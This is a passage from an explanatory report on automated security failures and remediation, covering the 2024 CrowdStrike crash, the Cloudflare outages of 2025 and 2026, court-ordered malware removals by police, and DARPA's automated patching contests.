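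The time limit on quarantine matters too, because files are deleted when it expires. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that CrowdStrike's software deletes quarantined files after 30 days, and asks them to request a restore at least five days before that. Some mistakes take longer to find. On 16 November 2012, 58 days after the Sophos error, the IT department of Ryerson University in Toronto was still telling users how to restore files from quarantine (Computing and Communications Services, *Update to the Sophos Anti-Virus issue*, 2012). A 30-day limit would have deleted those files four weeks earlier.

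## Updates sent to every machine at once: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025

The false alarms of 2006, 2012 and 2023 all reached customers through routine updates to detection data. Such an update can also break a machine without causing a false alarm. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out detection data that crashed Windows on millions of business computers, although its software had not quarantined or deleted anything.

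The usual safeguard is a staged rollout, which releases a change to a small group of machines first and to the rest only if those machines keep working. CrowdStrike staged updates to its program code but sent detection data to every machine at once, because it wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made a similar exception and had two large outages in late 2025.

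### Data that steered a kernel driver

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each protected computer. Part of the sensor is a driver in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch programs start and block harmful ones. When an ordinary program fails, Windows closes it and keeps running, but a kernel driver failure can stop the whole machine with a blue screen.

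CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It released new program code to its own staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, the company sent small files of behavior patterns for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes these files as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". The company did not stage their rollout, and customers could not control them as they could sensor versions. According to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*, the company sent such updates 10 to 12 times a day.

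The files were data, but they determined what the driver's code did. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote a template in code that listed the fields a rule could examine, and each rule specified what to match in each field. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a template for attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20 values.

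This did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard, meaning "accept anything", in field 21. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new rules in a file called Channel File 291, and one of them required a specific match in field 21. The crash happened as follows:

1. Windows notified the driver of activity on a named pipe.
2. The driver gathered 20 values about the event and put their memory addresses in a list.
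3. The new rule called for entry 21. Each entry took up eight bytes, so the driver read the eight bytes that began 160 bytes from the start of the list, just past its end.
4. Those bytes held an unrelated number. The driver checked only that it was not zero, then used it as an address.
5. The address did not point to valid memory. The driver tried to read from it anyway, and Windows halted the machine.

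Programmers call step 3 an out-of-bounds read. Checking that the list was long enough to contain the requested entry would have prevented it, and CrowdStrike added that check on 25 July. The company had designed this part of the sensor to cope with bad content, but according to the Windows crash record, ordinary error handling cannot catch this kind of fault.

The update was meant only to gather data about possible new attack techniques, which is among the mildest things a security agent does. A policy that required approval only for removing files or isolating machines would have let the update through.

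### Why the checks passed it

CrowdStrike tested the template and checked the new rules, but none of these tests or checks combined a specific match in field 21 with the code that supplied only 20 values. The automated development tests used 12 fixed cases, with manually chosen data that had a wildcard in field 21. A stress test in March used a rule that matched any possible value. Four rules released in March and April worked on customers' machines, but they also used wildcards.

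Before each release, a program called the Content Validator checked the new rules against the template's definition. The definition specified 21 inputs, so the validator accepted a rule that used all 21. Microsoft's driver certification tests could not have caught the problem either, because they used the content files that existed when CrowdStrike submitted the sensor version.

CrowdStrike says it released the July rules based on the March test, the validator's result and the earlier successes. Loading the file on a single Windows computer with a current sensor would very likely have revealed the fault, because the computer would have crashed at the next relevant notification from Windows.

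Requiring human approval would probably not have stopped the release. The reviewer would have seen that it had passed validation and that four similar rules had worked, and would have had about ten more requests to review that day. The reviewer would not have had evidence of how real machines behaved with the file installed.

### Withdrawn in 78 minutes, repaired over days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a good version at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that were switched off or disconnected throughout that period were not affected. In its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*, CrowdStrike told customers that the bad file could stay in its folder as long as a version from 05:27 or later was there too, because the sensor would use the newer one.

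The driver loads early so that it can catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. It could therefore crash Windows before the computer had a working connection to CrowdStrike, leaving little chance to download the newer file.

Repairing each machine meant starting it in safe mode and deleting the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. Disk encryption often made this harder, because computers protected by BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows, can require a long recovery key before such a repair. TechTarget reported on a workaround for CrowdStrike customers.

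Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. The effects were widespread because many of these devices belonged to organizations that run critical services. The outage disrupted airlines, health care organizations and government agencies. United Airlines was still warning of delays the next day, after Microsoft had sent hundreds of engineers to help customers.

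By the afternoon of 29 July, ten days after the release, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 percent of its level before the update. CrowdStrike says this number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so by this measure the recovery was essentially complete. At half an hour per machine, one estimate from the McAfee incident of 2010, repairing all 8.5 million machines by hand would have taken more than four million hours. The true total was probably lower because some organizations had faster methods. Microsoft observed that organizations with recent restore points recovered sooner, and that virtual and cloud machines were among the quickest to return.

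### How a staged rollout works

Three months after the outage, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance with the FBI and Australia's cyber security center. CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024) recommends that code and configuration changes alike pass through defined phases. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan the company published after its own outages, describes how its software releases already worked. Together they give roughly this procedure:

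1. The team decides in advance which measurements count as healthy, how long to wait at each stage and what to do if something fails.
2. The company installs the update on its own machines.
3. It releases the update to a canary group, a small set of customers' machines. The name comes from the birds that miners once carried to detect dangerous gas.
4. It waits while the machines do their normal work.
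5. If the measurements stay within the limits, the update goes to a larger group, often called a ring, and the wait begins again.
6. If they do not, the system automatically halts the release and rolls the affected machines back to the last known good version.

The canary group has to resemble the machines that get the update later. Microsoft's David Weston said in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* that rings, the successive groups that receive an update, help prevent "false assumptions" about location, hardware and other factors. A canary group made up only of Macs would not have exposed CrowdStrike's fault, which crashed only Windows machines.

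The group also has to be large enough for rare faults. If a fault hits one machine in *k*, and the company picks *n* canaries at random, the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*n*.

A group of 1,000 canary machines has less than a 10 percent chance of revealing a fault that hits one machine in 10,000, while a group of 50,000 has a chance of over 99 percent. CrowdStrike's fault was far more common among Windows machines with the relevant sensor versions, so even a handful of those machines would probably have revealed it.

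A crashed computer cannot report that it has crashed, so the vendor's health signal has to include a count of machines that stop reporting. The vendor also has to count them within the canary group. If that group is 1 percent of all machines and every one of them crashes, the total number of machines reporting falls by 1 percent, about as much as CrowdStrike's count varies in an ordinary week.

The right waiting period depends on when a fault would appear. An hour is long enough to catch a crash triggered by the next named-pipe event. But McAfee's false alarm of 2006 appeared only during on-demand scans, so an hour's wait would have missed it on machines that ran no scan. A vendor can trigger a scan on the canary machines instead of waiting for the next scheduled one.

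CISA warns that recovery plans need extra care when an update cannot be rolled back automatically, such as a driver that crashes the computer at startup. Halting the rollout protects computers that have not received the driver, but someone may still have to repair the canaries (the computers that received it first) by hand.

### One percent for one hour

If CrowdStrike had sent Channel File 291 to a random 1 percent of machines and held it there for an hour, about 85,000 devices would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99 percent of machines would have received the new rules an hour later.

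Crashing 85,000 computers would still be a serious incident. Releasing the update first to CrowdStrike's own machines and then to one customer machine in 10,000 could have cut the number to about 850 customer devices, but it would have added another wait.

The one-hour wait would have helped only if the system required evidence that the machines were healthy before it widened the release. In the real incident, CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file even though millions of machines were crashing. With only 85,000 crashes, complaints might have arrived more slowly. A system that widened the release after 60 minutes unless someone objected could have sent the file to everyone before anyone stopped it.

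The delay also leaves machines exposed, and a simple comparison shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let *q* be the probability that an update is faulty and *L* the loss when it crashes a machine. Let *r* be the probability per hour that a given machine suffers an attack that only this update would prevent, *A* the loss from such an attack, and *T* the wait in hours. For a machine outside the canary group, waiting makes sense when

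*q* × *L* > *r* × *T* × *A*.

CrowdStrike sends about 11 updates a day, or roughly 4,000 a year. If one of those would crash every machine, *q* is 1/4,000. If a successful attack also costs 100 times as much as a crash, waiting an hour is worthwhile unless *r* exceeds 1/400,000. Across 8.5 million machines, sending the update immediately would be better only if it prevented more than 21 successful attacks in its first hour.

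Apart from the number of updates, these inputs are illustrative, and the formula assumes that the canaries reveal every fault. It also treats each machine separately. The case for waiting is stronger if all of a hospital's computers could crash at once, because that does more harm than crashes on different days. It is weaker if malware is spreading between machines, because one infection leads to others. CrowdStrike's update was meant only to gather data on possible new techniques and would have prevented very few attacks in an hour, so the company had little reason to skip the wait.

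### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and changed its tests to try a specific match in every field. It also began testing every new rule before release and sending rules to canaries first, then to successively larger groups of machines. CRN reported that Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, told a congressional subcommittee that "we are now treating the content updates as code".

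Customers also gained control over when they receive content updates. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), they can set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical infrastructure, or hold machines on a particular version. A hospital can, for example, update its office laptops before the computers on its wards.

CrowdStrike says its sensor can now detect when a computer is crashing repeatedly and switch to a safe mode without human help. This would address the hardest part of the 2024 repair, since the computer would not need to reach a server or wait for a technician. An attacker who can crash a machine repeatedly might try to trigger safe mode to weaken the sensor, so it matters how much protection remains in that mode.

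### What Microsoft changed in Windows

In September 2024 Microsoft met security vendors to discuss how to roll out updates gradually across varied machines and how to pause or reverse a rollout, according to its *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). Microsoft later added requirements on updates to the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its program for security vendors. Under version 3.0 of the program, described in Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), members must release security updates gradually, use deployment rings, monitor the results and test their incident response.

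Microsoft also wants security products to depend less on the kernel. On 17 November 2026 it made its Windows endpoint security platform generally available on Windows 11. Security products that use the platform run their code outside the kernel, and the platform notifies them of file, process and registry activity and lets them block it. Windows has mechanisms to recover if a product or one of its rules causes trouble at startup.

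Vendors are only beginning to adopt it. Microsoft's *What's next* lists a Sophos product and a free Bitdefender product for the last quarter of 2026, and CrowdStrike's Falcon and a preview for Microsoft Defender for the first quarter of 2027. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu describes the platform as a way to "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, which suggests that Falcon will keep its kernel driver for now.

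CrowdStrike argues that defenders need kernel access because attackers operate there too, by exploiting legitimate drivers. Microsoft worries that a failure in the kernel can take down the entire device. Both points are sound, and together they support moving security functions out of the kernel when they work equally well elsewhere. This would reduce crashes but not false positives. A product outside the kernel could still block an essential Windows file, as McAfee's software did in 2010.

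Microsoft now offers Quick Machine Recovery, which can deliver fixes remotely to machines that can't start. After repeated startup failures, the computer loads a small recovery system, connects to the network and checks for a repair from Microsoft. The recovery system is separate from the main Windows installation, so a driver that crashes Windows should not stop it. It needs a network connection, and someone first has to identify the fault and publish a fix.

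Other new tools work without a fix for the particular fault. Windows 11 now has point-in-time restore, which returns a computer to an earlier state (Huculak, 2026, *We explain Windows 11’s multiple recovery options (and when to use them)*). Cloud Rebuild, available in a preview update, is another option for computers that won't boot (Harper, 2026, *Windows 11 Adds Cloud Rebuild To Rescue Bricked Computers*).

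### Cloudflare's first outage: a file that grew too large

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors. They block attacks and use a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. In this sense they are security agents, although they protect websites rather than individual computers. Cloudflare released software in stages but could send configuration changes to its whole network within seconds.

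On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare sent a bad file to its servers around the world by this route. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions. The bot model scores requests using a list of traits, called "features", which a database query regenerated every five minutes. After the change, the query also found a second set of tables and returned many features twice.

The servers had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, but it also reports that the bad file contained more than 200, so the number of features must have more than doubled. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software stopped with an error when the file exceeded the limit, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected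 bots could turn away real people.

Cloudflare was rolling out the database change gradually, but this did not protect the network, because any updated part of the database could produce a bad file that then went to every server. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to find. For a while the query sometimes ran on an updated part of the database and sometimes on an old one, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's staff suspected an attack, and became more suspicious when the company's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too.

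Errors on customer traffic began at 11:28 UTC. At 14:24 engineers stopped the creation of new files and confirmed that an old one worked, and by 14:30 they had sent it to the whole network. Most traffic then recovered, about three hours after the first errors, although the company put the outage at two hours and ten minutes in its later plan. Some services did not recover until 17:06.

Once Cloudflare's staff knew which file to replace, the rollback took minutes because they still controlled the servers and had a good copy. CrowdStrike also had a good copy, but could not deliver it to computers that crashed at startup. Cloudflare says its own security controls, however, kept staff from tools they needed during both outages. In November, many customers also could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that had failed.

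### The second outage: an emergency change and the switch beside it

On 5 December Cloudflare was responding to a vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The flaw let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in, and React's developers gave it the highest severity score, 10.0. Cloudflare had already released firewall rules to block such attacks, according to TechInformed (2025).

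The company then began to raise the amount of data its firewall held in memory from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte, to inspect more of each request. This protective change went out gradually (Cloudflare, 2025). During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they switched it off through the system that reaches every server within seconds.

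That second change caused the outage. Engineers used a "killswitch", an established procedure for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems. Nobody had used it before on a rule that runs another set of rules. The older traffic software correctly skipped the rule, but failed when it couldn't find the results the rule would have produced. The bug had been in the code for years.

The failure began at 08:47 UTC and affected customers who used both the older software and a particular set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. Staff reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later, about 25 minutes after the failure began.

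### Whether emergencies justify skipping stages

The argument for skipping stages is that attackers will exploit the delay. CISA notes that attackers can study a newly released patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack customers who have not installed it. Cloudflare considers it critical to update its bot detection often and quickly because attackers change their tactics.

The December outage is poor evidence for this argument. Cloudflare rolled out the change that protected customers in stages, and does not blame it for the failure. It skipped the stages for another change, which did not directly protect anyone. Delaying that other change might at most have delayed the larger memory limit, and the firewall rules already blocked known attacks.

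A brief staged rollout would probably have caught the fault. If Cloudflare had first switched the tool off on a representative 1 percent of its servers and waited five minutes, errors would have affected about 0.28 percent of its total traffic, and monitoring those servers separately could have triggered an alert in time to stop the change there. Those servers would have needed to handle traffic from customers who had both the older software and the affected firewall rules. Testing on employees' traffic alone might have missed the fault.

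Urgent protective changes are a harder case. When attackers are exploiting a flaw across the internet, *r* in the earlier comparison may be thousands of times higher than on a quiet day. But *q* also rises in an emergency, because people work in a hurry and use procedures in untried ways, as with the killswitch. A vendor can respond by shortening *T*. Three stages of five minutes each delay the last customer by 15 minutes and still catch a fault that causes immediate crashes, but they will miss one that takes a day to appear.

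Skipping every stage makes sense only when waiting even those few minutes would be more dangerous than risking a worldwide failure. This could be true of malware that spreads in minutes, if a rule can stop it and the vendor has already tested that rule on real machines. CISA lets each vendor weigh the risks and decide how fast to release urgent security fixes. Cloudflare, which had built its network around instant changes, concluded that they are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

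An instant worldwide change is easiest to justify when it withdraws a bad one. If Cloudflare had rolled out its reversal in stages on 5 December, the outage would have lasted longer. Returning to a configuration that worked an hour ago is fairly safe because the servers have just been running it. Disabling one component is riskier because it can leave a combination that has never run before. Cloudflare's killswitch disabled a component, so it needed the same testing as any other change.

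### Cloudflare in 2026

Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026 that it had finished the work prompted by the two outages. Its *Code Orange* (2026) describes Snapstone, a system that bundles configuration changes into packages, releases them gradually and rolls them back automatically if health measurements worsen. The company says most of its internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly.

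Servers that cannot read a file now keep the last good configuration if they can. If none is available, the response depends on the service. For bot detection, Cloudflare chose to let traffic through, which keeps websites online but may admit some bots. For a service that checks whether users may enter a private system, letting everyone in could be worse than an outage.

Changes to the service that runs customers' programs now go to free customers first. This protects the most critical services but puts more of the risk on free customers. The first stage may also miss faults in features that only paying customers use, so later stages still need their own waiting periods.

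An outage during this work showed that gradual release does not make a deletion reversible. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare deployed an automated task to remove internet address ranges that customers had asked it to stop handling. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task's request left a required value empty, so the server returned every range that customers had brought to Cloudflare, and the task began to delete them.

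The task worked through the ranges one after another, so an engineer could stop it partway, after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges, or 25 percent, making the services that used them unreachable. Many customers could restore their own ranges from Cloudflare's control panel. For about 300 ranges, the task had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services. Engineers finished restoring those settings on every server at 23:03 UTC, more than four hours after the task was stopped.

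Cloudflare plans to keep snapshots of these settings so that it can restore a working version almost immediately. It also plans to add a safeguard that automatically halts any process withdrawing or deleting address ranges too quickly or too broadly. This safeguard would work without checking whether a particular deletion is correct, so it could also have stopped a task whose instructions looked valid.

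## Deleting malware from other people's computers under court order

Police have deleted malware from thousands of other people's computers, usually without asking the owners, who had not removed it themselves. These deletions appear to have gone as planned. Three operations are well documented: the FBI's removal of web shells from mail servers in April 2021, European police's removal of the Emotet malware later that month, and the removal of the PlugX malware, which the US Justice Department announced in January 2025.

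The FBI relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the US rules of criminal procedure, which lets one judge authorize remote searches across the country when a computer crime has damaged machines in five or more judicial districts. The rule allows agents to "seize or copy" stored information but does not mention deletion. In its warrant applications, the FBI treats deleting malware as a way of seizing it.

### Web shells on Exchange servers

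In January and February 2021, hackers broke into computers running Microsoft Exchange Server, which organizations use to host their own email. They left web shells, small scripts that let an intruder control a server over the internet. Microsoft disclosed the attacks on 2 March. Many owners then cleaned their servers, but hundreds of web shells remained on US machines at the end of March.

In a sworn application released with the US Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), the FBI argued that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove the web shells. The shells had unique names and locations, which made them hard to find, and some owners lacked the skills to remove them.

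The FBI had the passwords to the web shells and listed the exact location of each shell. Agents planned to enter each web shell, copy it as evidence, and use it to send the server a command that would delete only the web shell file. They had tested the command on an FBI server, where it removed the web shell without affecting other files or services. The FBI also evaluated the code and briefed an outside expert on it.

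The application asked for 14 days from 9 April, and for permission to delay telling owners until 9 May at the latest. The FBI needed only a few days. On 13 April, the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021) reported the removal of hundreds of web shells. The FBI began emailing owners whose contact details were public and asking internet providers to inform the others. It had not patched the servers or looked for other malware on them.

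FBI agents copied each web shell before deleting it, which made the operation closer to quarantine than to the deletions in the Sophos and Defender incidents. But the FBI held the copies, so an owner who wanted to study one would have had to ask the FBI for it.

### Emotet: cut off in January, uninstalled in April

Emotet was malware that spread through email attachments, and its operators charged other criminals a fee to install their malware on infected computers. Those computers formed a botnet, a network of machines that criminals control as a group. Police and prosecutors from eight countries took over the botnet's servers in January 2021, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They replaced the malware's next update with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded it automatically and then contacted police servers,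 which recorded their addresses and forwarded none of their traffic.

Dutch police, quoted by Krebs on Security (2021), said this would leave the infection "quarantined", and German police used the same word. In practice it was containment, because the malware stayed in place and kept running but its operators could no longer reach it.

The police file also contained a routine to uninstall Emotet on 25 April, three months later. When SearchSecurity asked about the delay for its article *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, pointed to an earlier statement about collecting evidence and identifying victims so that the victims could fully clean their systems. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analyzed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, suggested that the delay gave administrators time to investigate and check for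 other infections. Officials had begun notifying victims in January through national computer emergency teams.

The uninstaller removed Emotet's service and the entry that launched it when Windows started. It then tried to move the program file to a temporary folder, but failed, according to the Malwarebytes analysis. Emotet would no longer start, but its file probably stayed on the disk. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), a notice to water utilities, adds that the uninstaller left in place any other malware that Emotet had installed.

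The number of machines that ran the uninstaller is unclear. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020, according to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. WaterISAC put the number still infected in April at roughly one million, while the BKA reported "more than 50,000" systems redirected to its servers. The BKA's figure is probably the better guide, because a machine could run the uninstaller only if it had downloaded the police file, and many never did. According to the FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), about 2,000 US computers had received the file by 19 February, although more than 45,000 appeared to be infected. A computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to receive the file.

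In the same application, the agent asked a judge to approve cutting US machines off from the botnet. The application does not mention an uninstaller or describe any test of the file. The agent sought the warrant "out of an abundance of caution", because foreign police had placed the file on the server. WaterISAC reported uncertainty over whether the April removal included US machines, and BornCity's *Details of Emotet uninstallation by law enforcement officials* mentions a debate about whether German law allowed it. The Emotet case is therefore better evidence that police can carry out a delayed removal than that a court approved one.

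### PlugX: nine warrants of two weeks

By 2025, deleting malware from other people's computers under court order had become "common practice" for the FBI and the Justice Department, according to TechTarget. The FBI had also sought a warrant against malware on home and small-office routers in its *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*.

PlugX is malware that gives hackers remote control of Windows computers. A group that the FBI links to the Chinese government used a version that spread through USB drives and contacted a server at an address built into its code. French police gained access to that server. Sekoia.io, a French security company, had found that a command from the server could make this version delete itself.

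The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the ninth warrant describes the procedure. When an infected computer contacted the server, the server requested its internet address. If the computer was in the US, the server sent the self-delete command, which removed the malware, its files and its startup entries. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions, or transmit the contents of the owner's files.

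The FBI obtained the first warrant on 28 August 2024. Each warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI kept renewing it until early January 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. At least 45,000 US internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use several addresses over time, so the success rate can't be calculated from these two figures.

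The FBI asked to delay notifying owners until 11 January 2025, because the removal could take weeks and publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware. An owner whose computer the FBI cleaned in August may have waited more than four months to hear about it. The FBI then notified the owners, many of them home users, through their internet providers.

### Why a wrong deletion was unlikely

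Neither an intruder's web shell on a mail server nor PlugX on a home computer has a legitimate use, so removing them could do little harm unless the command also affected something else. The FBI tested for that risk, but a few test machines cannot represent every configuration in use.

The malware itself carried out the deletion in all three operations. If the FBI had sent the PlugX command to a clean computer by mistake, there would have been no PlugX on it to run the command. Antivirus software lacks this protection because it can remove almost any file on a healthy machine, as McAfee's did with svchost.exe.

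The judge mainly limited what FBI agents could do. The Exchange warrant listed individual web shells and prohibited agents from copying or changing anything else unless it expressly allowed them to. The PlugX warrants instead approved a method for recognizing infected machines, which agents could apply at any hour to any machine that made contact. This is more like a company setting a policy for its automated security agent than approving each action. The FBI still had to return to court every two weeks, and by the ninth application it could report that it had sent thousands of commands and seen "a consistent rate of disinfection".

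A judge's approval is weaker evidence that the commands were safe, because the applications summarize the FBI's own tests and the computers' owners had no chance to challenge them beforehand.

### What owners lost by not being asked

Redmondmag's *FBI Deleted Hafnium Webshells* (2021) contrasts the FBI's action with Microsoft's cleanup tools, which organizations ran themselves. Breaking Defense's *Revealed* (2021) describes the removal of malware from private servers without advance notice as possibly unprecedented at that scale. The law firm Alston & Bird called the approach novel in *U.S. Takes Unprecedented Action to Disrupt State-Sponsored Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange*.

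Defenders can plausibly say that nearly every owner would have agreed, but this doesn't explain why the FBI could not ask. The FBI said a warning might reach the hackers, who could then alter the web shells and keep their access. That risk was serious in the Exchange case because the hackers could still use the web shells. It was smaller with Emotet once police had cut off its operators, and officials could begin notifying victims three months before the removal. The PlugX case is harder to judge because French police had access to the server that the malware contacted, but the hackers might have had other ways into the same machines.

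Late notice also makes it harder for owners to investigate. A company that finds PlugX on a laptop may need to know which documents the hackers took and whether it has to warn customers. The self-delete command removed the malware's folder, which could have held clues, and the FBI's affidavit does not mention copying it first. By January the company might also have overwritten its own logs from August.

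After the malware was removed, intruders could still break into an unpatched Exchange server, and an infected USB drive could presumably bring PlugX back. The Justice Department urged Exchange owners to patch their servers and look for other malware, but with the malware gone, an owner who missed the notice would have had one less sign that anything was wrong.

Isolated failures caused by the removals could also easily have gone unreported. If a mail server failed on 10 April 2021, its administrator had no reason to suspect the FBI. PlugX could not report back after deleting itself, so the server that sent the deletion command would receive nothing more from it, whether the computer had been cleaned or had crashed. Officials reported no damage, and the narrow commands make widespread damage unlikely.

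### Germany's new powers in 2026

A German law approved in November 2026 gives federal police explicit powers to delete malware remotely. The Bundestag passed it on 12 November with the votes of the governing parties (*Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz*, 2026), and the upper house approved it on 20 November (dpa-AFX, *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*, 2026).

The German government's June version, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), would let police read, change or delete data connected with an attack, including on victims' computers and without the victims' knowledge. Its explanatory notes give examples that resemble the Emotet and PlugX operations, such as redirecting infected machines or sending an uninstall command already built into the malware. The notes also list installing patches on connected devices, which the FBI did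 not do in its Exchange operation.

Under the June version, police must limit their changes to attack-related data as far as possible. They must also reverse the changes if this is technically possible and does not defeat the purpose. For example, they would have to remove their own software but would not put the malware back.

The bill requires a judge's order only when police enter a private system without consent in a way that could let them collect data. In an emergency, a senior official can give the order, which lapses unless a court confirms it within three days. Police could therefore delete malware from some company servers without a judge's order, whereas the FBI obtained warrants for both the Exchange and PlugX operations. Police would have to notify the owner of any system they entered. According to the bill's notes, victims would usually consent because the intervention protects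 them.

### What a company's own agent could match

A company's security agent has some advantages over the police. The company owns the machines and can settle consent in advance through its policies. It rarely has a reason to hide a deletion from its IT staff, who can report problems the same day. It can also test a removal on machines configured like its employees' machines, which the FBI could not do when the machines belonged to thousands of unknown owners.

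The agent can make a copy before it deletes anything, as the FBI did with the web shells, and leave the copy where the company's investigators can reach it. The company can limit the agent's permission to named malware and exact files, and have it expire after two weeks unless someone reviews the results and renews it. These safeguards don't slow down individual responses.

Identifying an exact target is harder. For malware that the vendor has already studied, an agent can match the file's hash and use a removal routine that the vendor has tested. It cannot do this for a program that merely behaves suspiciously. Some malicious files also have a legitimate use. An infected spreadsheet may hold the only copy of a department's budget, and deleting the file would destroy the budget too.

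The police also had time. The FBI's Exchange warrant began 38 days after Microsoft disclosed the attacks, though intruders could still use the web shells throughout that period. Nearly a year passed between the earliest PlugX contacts the FBI counted and its first PlugX warrant. An agent facing ransomware may have only minutes, which is too little time to study an unfamiliar program, test its removal and find out what else depends on it.

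An automated defense agent can separate containment from deletion, as police did with Emotet. Isolating the machine or quarantining the file may stop the attack within seconds, and staff can decide about permanent deletion after they have collected evidence and checked for other infections. But if the malware keeps encrypting files on an isolated machine, the agent also has to stop the process, even though that destroys whatever the process held in memory.

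## Machines that write and install their own patches: the DARPA contests of 2016 and 2025

The flaw that let malware in remains after the malware is deleted. Closing it usually takes a patch, which the software's vendor writes and its customers install. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held two contests for systems that write patches without human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge final of August 2016, seven systems also installed their patches on programs in use and lost points for any downtime. In the AI Cyber Challenge final of August 2025, the systems submitted patches to judges and changed no running software.

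### How the 2016 contest priced a patch

Each system defended its own copies of the same network programs, which the organizers had written to contain flaws. It searched the programs for flaws, attacked its rivals' copies and replaced its own with patched versions. The game lasted 96 rounds of at least five minutes each. Most rounds used 15 programs, and 82 appeared in all.

For each program in each round, a system earned

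100 × availability × security × evaluation.

In *House Rules* (2018), Price, Zhivich and colleagues, who helped organize the contest, explain the design of these factors. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the program failed functional tests or used too much time or memory. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 as the system's own exploits succeeded against more of its six rivals.

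Installing a patch took the program offline for one round, during which it scored nothing. The organizers wanted to imitate real networks, where downtime is expensive. Once back online, the patched program lost points if it ran more than 5 percent slower, used more than 5 percent extra memory or no longer worked properly.

| State of one program in one round | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Points |
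|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no successful attack | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| Original, exploited by a rival | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Offline for a patch | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Patched, working normally | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| Patched, somewhat slow | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 180 |
| Patched, own exploit works on three rivals | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 300 |

A system earned no more points for a perfect patch than for an original program that nobody attacked. It lost 200 points at the start by installing the patch, then gained 100 in each later round in which a rival would otherwise have exploited the program. If the patch cut availability below 0.5, the system would have scored higher by leaving the program unpatched, even if rivals exploited it in every round.

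### Round 40

Round 40 had 15 programs in play, one of which was exploited on at least one system. A system that had left its programs unchanged would have scored 14 × 200 + 100 = 2,900 points. *the only winning move* (2016), a blog post that analyzes DARPA's scoring data, gives 2,897 points for Mayhem, the eventual winner, built by the company ForAllSecure. Mechanical Phish, built by the university team Shellphish, scored 1,048.

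Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, traced this collapse to a patch that Mechanical Phish installed in round 39. The measured performance of all its other patched programs then dropped sharply, so the system withdrew their patches too, causing more downtime. It earned 3,808 points over rounds 40 to 42, while an idle system would have earned 8,700.

The withdrawn patches may have been fine. Shellphish concluded that the performance measurement of one program could affect the others, and two other teams reported similar problems to it. Price and colleagues describe a system that removed patches from programs with perfect availability, because an unrelated program was overloading the same server. Automatic rollback can therefore itself cause an outage if it relies on a bad measurement.

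### When the systems patched, and whether it paid

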